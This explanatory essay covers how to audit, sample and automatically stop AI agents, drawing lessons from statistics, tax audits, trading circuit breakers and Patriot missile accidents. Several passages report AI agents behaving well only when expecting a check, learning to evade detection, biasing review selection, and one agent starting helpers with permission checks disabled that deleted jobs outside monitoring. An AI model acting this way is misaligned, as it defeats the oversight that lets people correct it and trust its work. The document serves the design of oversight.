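The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor catches 80% of them, the limit rises to 1.25%, and at the testers' catch rate of 13.6% it exceeds 7%.

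An error rate just below the 1% limit would still mean nearly ten harmful actions a day for the example team. At the team's actual rate of one in 1,000, even a perfect auditor would find no harmful actions in 300 checks about three-quarters of the time.

To show that a harm occurs less than once in a million actions, the team would need three million clean checks. At 48 checks a day and 250 working days a year, that would take 250 years. Checking all 960 daily actions would still take 12.5 years. The team would have replaced its agents many times by then, and a clean record for one model is weak evidence about the next. For very rare, very serious harms, it's better to remove the permission that makes the harm possible or to keep an approval step.

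Finding a common failure takes far fewer audits than finding a rare one. *Comprehension Audits* calculates that if a quarter of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 would, the same chance requires about 4,600 audits.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that collect and analyse studies of how people work with AI, and its checks show how small random samples can be in practice. A separate audit agent rejudged 30 random papers at each of three stages. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers looked relevant and 83% of those made after reading the full text. The disagreements at the second stage arose because the auditor couldn't open the paper. At the last stage, it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. By the rule of three, up to about one paper in ten could still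 contain such an error. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they sensibly describe as a sanity check, not a formal study of reliability.

### Factory inspection and changing the sampling rate

Manufacturers have long faced the same problem, because testing every item may take too long, cost too much or destroy the product. In acceptance sampling, which became common during the Second World War, a buyer tests a random sample from each batch and accepts the whole batch if the number of defects is low enough.

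The example team could treat each day's actions as a batch, check 48, and accept the day if at most one is faulty. It would accept about 92% of days on which 1% of actions were faulty, but only 9% of days on which 8% were. This distinguishes a reliable process from a bad one, but at the team's actual rate of one harmful action in 1,000, almost every day would pass. The method suits buyers who can name a defect rate they would tolerate. A company can tolerate a few badly formatted invoices, but probably not a few deleted databases.

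A factory's customer can also refuse a batch before using it, whereas an agent's actions have usually taken effect by the time someone checks them, unless the work is staged for review. For example, an agent might draft 200 emails and a person might check 20 of them before any are sent. If a fifth of the drafts contain the same error, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors they see has about a 97% chance of noticing it and can then hold back the whole batch. If only one draft is bad, the chance of catching it is 8%.

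Inspectors adjust how much they check based on what they find. Under the US military's old sampling rules, which many civilian companies adopted, they tightened inspection when two out of five consecutive batches failed and returned to normal after five in a row passed. They could also inspect a supplier's work less after a long run of good batches. A team can adjust its checks on agents in the same way, provided it returns to heavier checking whenever an agent's model or permissions change.

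The usual 95% confidence level holds only if the auditor fixed the number of checks in advance. An auditor who looks at the results every day and stops as soon as they seem good enough will be misled more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a method called testing by betting. Suppose an auditor wants to test the claim that at most 1% of actions are faulty. The auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets against the claim. Each faulty action multiplies the money by 10, and each clean one multiplies it by 10/11. These odds are fair if exactly 1% of actions are faulty, so if the claim is true, the auditor has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20, however often they look at the total. Two faults in the first 18 checks would turn the €1 into almost €22, so the auditor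 could reject the claim and start checking more actions immediately.

To justify checking fewer actions, the auditor needs a second bet, against the claim that at least 5% of actions are faulty. With odds that allow for an occasional fault, 65 clean checks are enough to reject that claim. A test with a fixed number of checks would need 59, so being able to look at the results at any time requires six more checks.

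*Adaptive auditing* also runs two bets at once, one against the claim that the system has no serious failure mode and the other against the claim that the auditor has a way of finding one. The result stays valid even if the auditor concentrates on cases that seem likely to fail. In the paper's experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. That is possible when failures are common enough to find quickly, but it doesn't help with harms that occur in one case in a million.

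*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) goes further and uses a confidence score for each AI decision to choose whether to audit it. The method aims to audit as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape auditing below a chosen target. But the auditor learns whether a decision was wrong only by checking it, so some decisions with the highest confidence scores need checking too. Otherwise, the auditor couldn't discover that the confidence had become misplaced.

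### Does the prospect of an audit deter anyone?

The best evidence on deterrence comes from taxes. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, before filing began, it sent letters to randomly chosen filers in both groups, telling some that they would be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

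Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that they reported themselves. Letters that said an audit was certain had a stronger effect than letters that gave a 50% chance of one. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the amounts declared for income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported to the authority, because people evaded tax on well under 1% of that income, compared with roughly 40% of self-reported income. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, attributes Denmark's low overall evasion more to third-party reporting than to a moral reluctance to cheat.

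The experiment is good evidence that audits deter people, since those who faced one were chosen at random. But the letters threatened at least a 50% chance of an audit, so they don't show that a 5% chance would have had much effect.

It is less clear that deterrence works on AI agents. A filer who receives a letter can correct the return to avoid a fine. An agent pays no fine, and it may start its next session with no record of having been caught. Its conduct changes mainly when someone retrains it, rewrites its instructions or removes a permission. An audit can prompt any of these changes, but they correct a fault after it has occurred rather than deter it. The threat of an audit may work better on the people involved, such as a developer who gives the agent overly broad permissions or a supplier who is paid only if its work passes.

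Telling an agent that someone may audit its work could still change its behaviour. In Apollo Research's report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of the AI safety organisation note that both AI models and human reviewers act differently when they suspect a test. An agent might therefore behave well only where it expects a check, which would make the audited actions look better than the rest.

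Training on audit results carries a similar risk, because a model can learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the fault. When Anthropic added an automated check to its reinforcement learning environments in 2026, it modified the check to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

The agents also shouldn't choose the sample. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) asked agents to send about 1% or 0.5% of requests to human review at random, regardless of content. They chose less randomly when they shared inputs or when the inputs had a structure they could reason about. For example, ten agents that apply the same reasoning to the same request number may all send it to review or all let it through. Ordinary software can draw the sample with a random number generator after the work is finished, when the agent can no longer change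 its behavior.

Denmark's third-party reports may be easier to copy than its letters. If an agent says it paid an invoice, software can compare the amount and account number with the bank's record. It can do that for every payment, so a person needs to sample only the actions that have no independent record.

### What do AI companies sample?

Few companies publish both the share of agent actions they check and what the checks find. Anthropic has published some sampling rates for the automated monitors that read its internal traffic after the fact. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's report covering February to July, lists these rates. The last column shows how many times a fault would have to occur, on average, before a monitor read one case.

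| Internal traffic | Share read by a monitor | Average occurrences before a monitor reads one |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-reasoning output from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 4 |
| Extended-reasoning output with signs of tool use | 5% | 20 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 5,000 |

This is risk-weighted sampling in which software reads the samples. The rates are sensible if the categories match the risks, but a one-off harmful action in the fourth row had only a 1 in 500 chance of being read. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

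People read far less. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 after further filtering. They estimate from the flag rate that those 50 are at most 0.0001% of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. The roughly 1,000 alerts sent to OpenAI's staff were between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions.

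These aren't random samples, so they can't show how much the monitors miss. But reading 50 random transcripts a week instead would reveal very little. If reviewers found no faulty transcripts in a year, the rule of three would put the fault rate below about one in 870. Pistillo and colleagues' estimate implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so more than 57,000 a week could still be faulty.

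Planted errors can test approvers, and they would also be a better use of these reviewers' time. Pistillo and colleagues propose placing them across all agent activity, for example as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US clinical laboratories already have to take a similar test, in which they process samples without knowing the correct results. Apollo has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but no company has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them. Without such results, outsiders can't fill in d in the formula. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also measuring d by having people judge old cases again with plenty of time and comparing their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

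Random sampling can easily miss rare events. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and confirmed four break-ins. If each break-in had appeared in only one transcript, a perfect reviewer reading a random 5% sample, about 24 million transcripts, would have had a 19% chance of finding at least one. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations involved. Sampling separately from each partner's evaluations would have guaranteed that someone checked some of that partner's transcripts, but not that they checked the ones containing break-ins.

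A random sample can also include only actions that were recorded. The security blog describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the company's automated monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

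## What do trading controls show about automatic stops?

A random check usually comes too late to prevent a single serious mistake. If a team can describe the trouble in advance, it can set a tripwire that stops the system automatically. Financial markets have used tripwires for decades because trading programs send orders much faster than anyone could approve them.

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made about four million trades by mistake in 45 minutes. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 33 years of full-time work to approve them. Even a few seconds of review per order would have been too slow for many trades, because prices change in that time.

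Automated checks take almost no time. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade*, an industry education sheet, reports that an order passes an exchange's risk checks and trades in less than a millisecond. That time includes the trade itself but not any checks the broker runs first. Even at a full millisecond each, checking all 960 of the example team's daily actions would take about one second, compared with 16 hours for a person.

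### What replaced approval

People at trading firms approve the trading program instead of each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise a trading algorithm before the firm uses it or substantially changes it. The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. RTS 6 also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that staff can use the kill switch selectively.

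In the US, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer in a hurry can't loosen them. Each broker sets its own limits.

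Exchanges also have automatic stops. Since 2013, US price bands have kept each share within a set percentage of its recent average price, generally 5% for large companies. Market-wide halts respond to a fall in the whole market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator FINRA wrote for the SEC, explains how these halts work.

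| Control | Trigger | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits (EU and US) | An order exceeds the firm's limit, for example on price or size | Software blocks the order before it reaches the market | In the EU, risk staff and a designated person can allow an exception |
| Repetition limit (EU) | A strategy has run a preset number of times | Software disables the trading system | A designated member of staff turns it back on |
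| Alerts (EU) | The system detects unexpected trading | Staff get an alert within five seconds | Staff deal with the cause |
| Price bands (US) | A share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes | An auction sets a new price |
| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading pauses for 15 minutes | Auctions set new prices |
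| Market-wide closure (US) | The index falls 20% | All share trading stops for the day | Trading resumes the next trading day |

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital had trading limits, but they weren't connected to the software that sent its orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the company's eight order-routing servers, leaving the eighth with code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares and hadn't retested the code afterward. One morning, the old code handled 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each one, however many shares it had already traded. Knight lost more than $460 million. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

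Staff had several chances to notice the error. Between about 8:01 a.m. and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about it. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

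A connected limit would have acted almost at once. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it bought and the shares it sold short. At an even pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. A person who took one minute to read an alert and press a button would have let through nearly $150 million of trades.

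Knight's technology staff tried to fix the problem but made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running the old code too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router. The router handled at least 1% of all US share trading, so disconnecting it was a big decision to make in a few minutes without instructions. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on this. A team with a kill switch should agree in advance when to use it, for example if nobody has found the cause after two minutes.

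The SEC also thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. An approval step like this takes a few minutes per software release, so it can be worthwhile even where approving each order would be impossible.

### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. The trader checked a field that normally shows an order's value, but a data feed was down and the software had filled in a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

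At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The trader overrode all the "soft" warnings with one click. A single overloaded prompt can apparently have the same effect as the approval fatigue that usually builds up over many prompts. One warning concerned the order's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. A check that can't get its data should block the action. A final window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

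Hard limits, which traders can't override, had already removed $248 billion from the order. They applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so everything below those sizes went through. A hard limit on the total size of the order would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup had set such a limit for its New York desk in 2013, but not for its European desk.

The trading algorithm also limited the damage by selling slowly. It received orders worth $189 billion and started to spread them over the rest of the day, while other controls suspended many of them. When the trader cancelled everything at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion. A speed limit gives people time to find a mistake, even though it doesn't detect the mistake itself. Citigroup still lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking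 supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

Monitoring staff contributed little during those 14 minutes. The software took about six seconds to generate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk because of staff leave. Staff there did not escalate the alerts, and were phoning colleagues to find out why the market was falling. Another team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. RTS 6 sets a five-second deadline for the alert, but requires only that staff respond "in a timely manner".

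### The five-second pause

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 suggests that a very short stop can sometimes be enough. The Dow Jones share index fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then rebounded within minutes. At the time, a market-wide halt required a fall of at least 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have triggered one.

The futures exchange operator CME had a more sensitive control. Its software pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders pushes the price beyond a preset range. At 2:45:28 p.m. it paused the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, for five seconds. CME Group reported that trading resumed at 1056.75 and that the price rose to 1097 in the next three minutes, a gain of nearly 4%.

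The original source of the selling continued after the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings, reports that a fund manager's selling program ran until 2:51. But selling pressure eased after the pause, and more buyers entered the market. Five seconds was apparently long enough for other traders, or their programs, to respond to the low price.

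In later testimony, CME Group pointed out that shares, which had no such pause, kept falling after the futures had stopped. CME was defending its own product, and one afternoon can't show what would have happened without the pause. Still, the two markets had moved almost together until then, so the pause probably helped. It didn't protect everything linked to the futures, since some shares fell as low as one cent. CME's current system also pauses related futures and options, according to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*.

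### When one pause leads to another

On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, puts the total above 1,300. Of the 1,278 pauses, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Those 1,058 pauses affected only 327 products, an average of more than three each.

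A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, and nearly half of those shares had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Investors therefore had trouble working out what the funds were worth. A five-minute pause did not supply the missing prices, and some funds paused again within a minute of reopening. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage firm Convergex, thought market makers made this worse. These firms normally stand ready to buy and sell, but many stayed out of the auctions that reopened trading.

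Missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung sharply, even though all those shares had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products never paused. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy) attributes the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a drop in the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

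Exchanges can reduce repeat pauses by making the restart depend on market conditions as well as elapsed time. By March 2020, two exchanges had a safeguard that delayed reopening if the orders they had received would move the price too far. After that month's market-wide halts, exchange-traded products with this safeguard were less likely to pause again than those on Nasdaq, which didn't have it. The products differed in other ways, but Nasdaq has since added the safeguard.

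### March 2020 and the rush to sell

The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, triggering a market-wide halt each day. Software stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. CME stopped trading in its futures by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in all during the delay.

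The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that run the halts, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was not neutral. Price swings subsided after each halt, but the index also fell further each time, and nobody knows what it would have done without a halt. The group also concluded that volatility returned to January levels, but its detailed analysis shows this only for exchange-traded products. Other securities settled at the higher level typical of that spring.

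A halt could also cause the fall it is meant to prevent, if traders hurry to sell before trading stops. This is known as the magnet effect. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited evidence from China, where selling intensified as the market approached a 7% trigger, and recommended raising the first US trigger to 10%. But China's trigger closed the market for the rest of the day, which gives traders more reason to hurry than a 15-minute pause does.

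The Working Group found no sign of the effect in March 2020. On 11 March, for example, the index fell 6.07% and then rose again without reaching the 7% trigger. But this evidence is limited, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to sell ahead of them. Only the halt on 18 March followed a gradual fall, which lasted about two hours. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which ends trading for the day and so gives traders the strongest reason to sell early.

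In October 1997, a 30-minute trading halt ended at 3:06 p.m., and a second halt closed the market at 3:30. Many in the industry thought that having two triggers so close together had added to the selling.

### How to set a tripwire

Setting a tripwire means choosing a signal, a threshold, the length of the pause, and who may restart the system. The signal should measure the total harm that could build up. Citigroup's limits on single shares, for example, did not account for the size of the whole order. The signal should also go straight to the software that can stop the system, which Knight's signals did not do.

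A lower threshold causes more false stops, while a higher one stops a faulty agent later. Suppose the example team wants to stop an agent that deletes files by mistake. Each agent does eight one-hour tasks a day, so the ten agents do 1,600 tasks in 20 working days. An agent deletes two files on average in a normal task, with random variation. Once in those 20 days, an agent keeps deleting files it should have left alone. The tripwire pauses an agent when it tries to delete more files in one task than the threshold.

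Each false stop leaves one agent idle for half an hour, long enough to take six actions. Restoring a wrongly deleted file takes as much time as 20 actions.

| The agent stops when it tries to delete | False stops in 20 days | Actions lost to false stops | Cost of restoring files, in actions | Total cost, in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4th file | 229 | 1,372 | 60 | 1,432 |
| A 6th file | 27 | 159 | 100 | 259 |
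| An 8th file | 1.8 | 11 | 140 | 151 |
| A 10th file | 0.1 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| A 20th file | 0 | 0 | 380 | 380 |

Stopping at the eighth file results in the smallest total loss. If the loss from restoring a file were equal to 1,000 actions, it would be better to stop at the fourth, even though one normal task in seven would then set off the tripwire. Shorter pauses also justify a stricter threshold. With the original restoration figure, if someone could clear each false stop in one minute instead of 30, it would be best to stop at the fifth file. CME can likewise use a sensitive trigger because a false stop delays its customers by only a few seconds.

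Thresholds also go out of date. In 1988, US exchanges set their first market-wide trigger at a 250-point fall in the Dow, which was then 12%. By October 1997 they had raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only a 4.5% fall. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. Similarly, an agent's limit on deleted files could become too strict as the company's projects grow.

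Citigroup had the opposite problem. One of its controls suspended trading in a share if the price moved more than 5%. Staff raised this threshold to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken order two years later. The new threshold was so loose that the control suspended only eight of the orders. A temporary change to a threshold should have an end date, after which the old value returns unless someone renews the change.

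The right length for a pause depends on what can happen during it. A market can reopen on a timer because other traders use the time to reconsider. An agent that resumes after five seconds will probably continue making the same mistake, so a person or an automated reviewer needs to check what it was doing before it resumes. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, hands control back to the user after repeated refusals.

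Under RTS 6, if a firm still wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, its risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This is allowed only temporarily, for a specific trade, and in exceptional circumstances. At Citigroup, by contrast, the trader who made the mistake could override the soft warnings about it. Restarting after a tripwire also requires approval, which adds its own wait for a response. In the example, though, someone would have to deal with about two false stops a month instead of 960 requests a day.

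### Would the same controls work for AI agents?

Software can recalculate the S&P 500 every second, and a sudden fall is bad news for most investors, but no single number shows that a coding agent is doing damage. A team can count deleted files, money spent, messages sent or failed commands, and those counts would catch an agent that repeats an error thousands of times, as Knight's router did. They would miss an agent that emails one patient's records to the wrong address, because that is only one message. If most of the example team's harmful actions are like this, a tripwire based on volume will stop very few of them.

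A broker also knows roughly how much it can afford to lose, and RTS 6 requires firms to base their risk limits partly on their capital. A hospital can't easily say how many wrongly sent records it could tolerate, so it would do better to block all messages to unknown addresses than to set a daily limit.

Trading has rules for reversing some mistakes. In March 2020, options exchanges used their rules for obvious errors to cancel about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the market-wide halts began. No such rule can undo an email once someone has read it. The rules have limits even in markets, and Knight had to bear the loss on its mistaken trades. A kill switch can cancel only orders that have not yet gone through.

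Stopping can do damage too. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases could leave some customers in neither, so its tripwire should let it finish the current step or undo it. If other agents keep relying on the stopped agent's last results, they may make the same kind of error as investors who had to value funds without current share prices.

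Agents are easier to supervise than trading systems in one respect. Knight's mistaken trading cost it about $10 million for every minute it continued, while the example team's agents each take one consequential action every five minutes. A person who gets an alert may therefore have time to respond before the agent acts again. That time doesn't help when a single action has a very large effect, such as a command that deletes thousands of files.

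### What regulators say about agents that trade

Existing trading rules probably cover many AI agents. The FCA uses a European definition of algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. The definition doesn't depend on the type of program, so a firm whose language-model agent makes those decisions would presumably need the same order limits, alerts and kill switch as any other algorithmic trading firm. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders that a broker sends to the market, including orders from customers who trade through the broker's connection.

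FINRA's guidance for 2026 shows that some brokers still haven't put these controls in place properly. *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that let an exchange set their financial limits without their involvement or don't document a yearly review of their controls. A broker that accepted an AI vendor's default limits without examining them might well face similar criticism.

Rules for AI agents are less developed. Hsu and colleagues report that the model risk guidance US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. They also found no published standard for stating an agent's permissions and limits in a form that others can test. Their proposal is a working draft, though Hsu previously led one of those agencies.

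For agents that act without a person approving each action, they propose that software should block any action outside preset limits. If the agent can't continue, the system should move into a safe state that the firm has already tested, and notify a person afterwards. A change to the model, its tools or its access could require new tests or invalidate the old ones. They also point out that banks increasingly build many agents on one shared platform, where a template that grants too much access would affect every agent at once. A limit on each agent would then be too weak, as Citigroup's limit on each share was, and the bank would need a limit on the agents' combined activity.

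Hsu and colleagues worry that if a serious accident happens before a shared framework exists, regulators will respond with crude rules. The history of market halts partly supports this worry. US exchanges introduced the first halts after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987, then spent more than 20 years adjusting triggers that turned out to be too high or too low.

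## What do air and missile defences show about decisions made in seconds?

A ship's crew can't pause an incoming missile the way an exchange can stop trading for five minutes while people work out what went wrong. A missile flying at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, covers 20 kilometres in 29 seconds. In that time the crew has to detect it, identify it, decide whether to fire, and hit it.

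Suppose the defenders need to hit an attacking missile at least five kilometres away, and their own missile takes five seconds to get that far. The attacking missile reaches that point 22 seconds after detection, so they have to launch within 17. If the radar and its software need seven seconds to track and identify the target, a person has ten seconds to decide, with no time for a second shot if the first one misses. If four missiles arrive together and a person takes ten seconds over each, three get through. Detecting them at 40 kilometres would allow 39 seconds instead of ten, but a missile that flies just above the sea stays below the horizon until it is much closer.

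A propeller drone is a far slower threat. At 50 metres a second, it takes nearly seven minutes to cover the same 20 kilometres, long enough for a person to study it and consult colleagues. But if 40 arrive together, the crew has only about ten seconds for each. Automatic fire is therefore useful against very large attacks as well as very fast ones.

### Consent, veto and preset limits

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

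The operator is in the loop in the first of these modes and on the loop in the second. A weapon can also act alone within limits that people set beforehand. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, has settings ranging from manual control to automatic fire at targets that meet criteria the crew has entered, though the crew can still intervene if there is time.

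Consent and veto give different results only when the operator doesn't answer in time. A system that needs consent then holds its fire and may let a real attack through, while one that allows a veto fires and may hit something harmless. Let q be the chance that a target the system calls hostile really is. The veto does less harm if:

q × loss from a missed attack > (1 − q) × loss from a mistaken shot

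If a mistaken shot is ten times as bad as a missed attack, q has to be above 91%. The operator's speed doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects how often the default applies but not which default is better. The armed forces therefore need to know how reliable the system's classifications are where they plan to use it.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the firing logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a wasted shot matters little. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft are common. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles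 leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. The Army considered the results a success and kept relying on automatic mode.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the jet fit them as it descended to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

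Other safeguards failed too. The battery sent the Tornado an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery reached headquarters through a neighbouring one and had little information about the wider airspace.

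The ministry says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because the two accounts start the clock at different moments. Even a minute was too short to discover that the plane's equipment had failed. But the crew could have avoided the accident without knowing that, by holding their fire. The ministry says the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous, though, if a real missile had been heading for them.

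Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because Patriot was in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

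The commanders had improvised an approval step using a control meant for something else, so one setting meant both "get ready" and "fire". The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers a judgement made in hindsight. A coding agent would have the same design flaw if pressing "resume" also approved every action in its queue.

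### Why did the crews trust it?

Patriot had done its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, reported in *Patriot System Performance* that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes.

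Nine of the ten targets that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles, but the only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are a reason to set separate firing rules for each type of target, since a veto may be justified for some types and not others.

Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the area, and the board estimated that friendly aircraft could have appeared on their radars millions of times. If they appeared two million times, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two accidents. No operator could learn from experience to expect such a rare error. The example team's reviewer has a similar problem, because they rarely see a harmful request.

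But the Army also had prewar tests showing that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley reports that this information never reached the crews' training or procedures. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and its own board later criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" during 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

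The general in charge of air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He had argued against automatic mode for years, so he is not a neutral observer, but he recorded his warnings in a working paper in 1992, so they are more than hindsight.

### What changed afterwards

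After the second accident, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made further accidents less likely, but a ballistic missile can arrive before permission is given. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how the approval step would have affected the defence against them. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

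The Army also changed the software, added more checks on firing decisions, and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. It tried a larger coordination centre, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements alone. But in a test of the new software a few years after the war, Hawley found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent. The crews had completed their training sessions without reaching the required standard, so the test wasn't a fair measure of the new arrangement.

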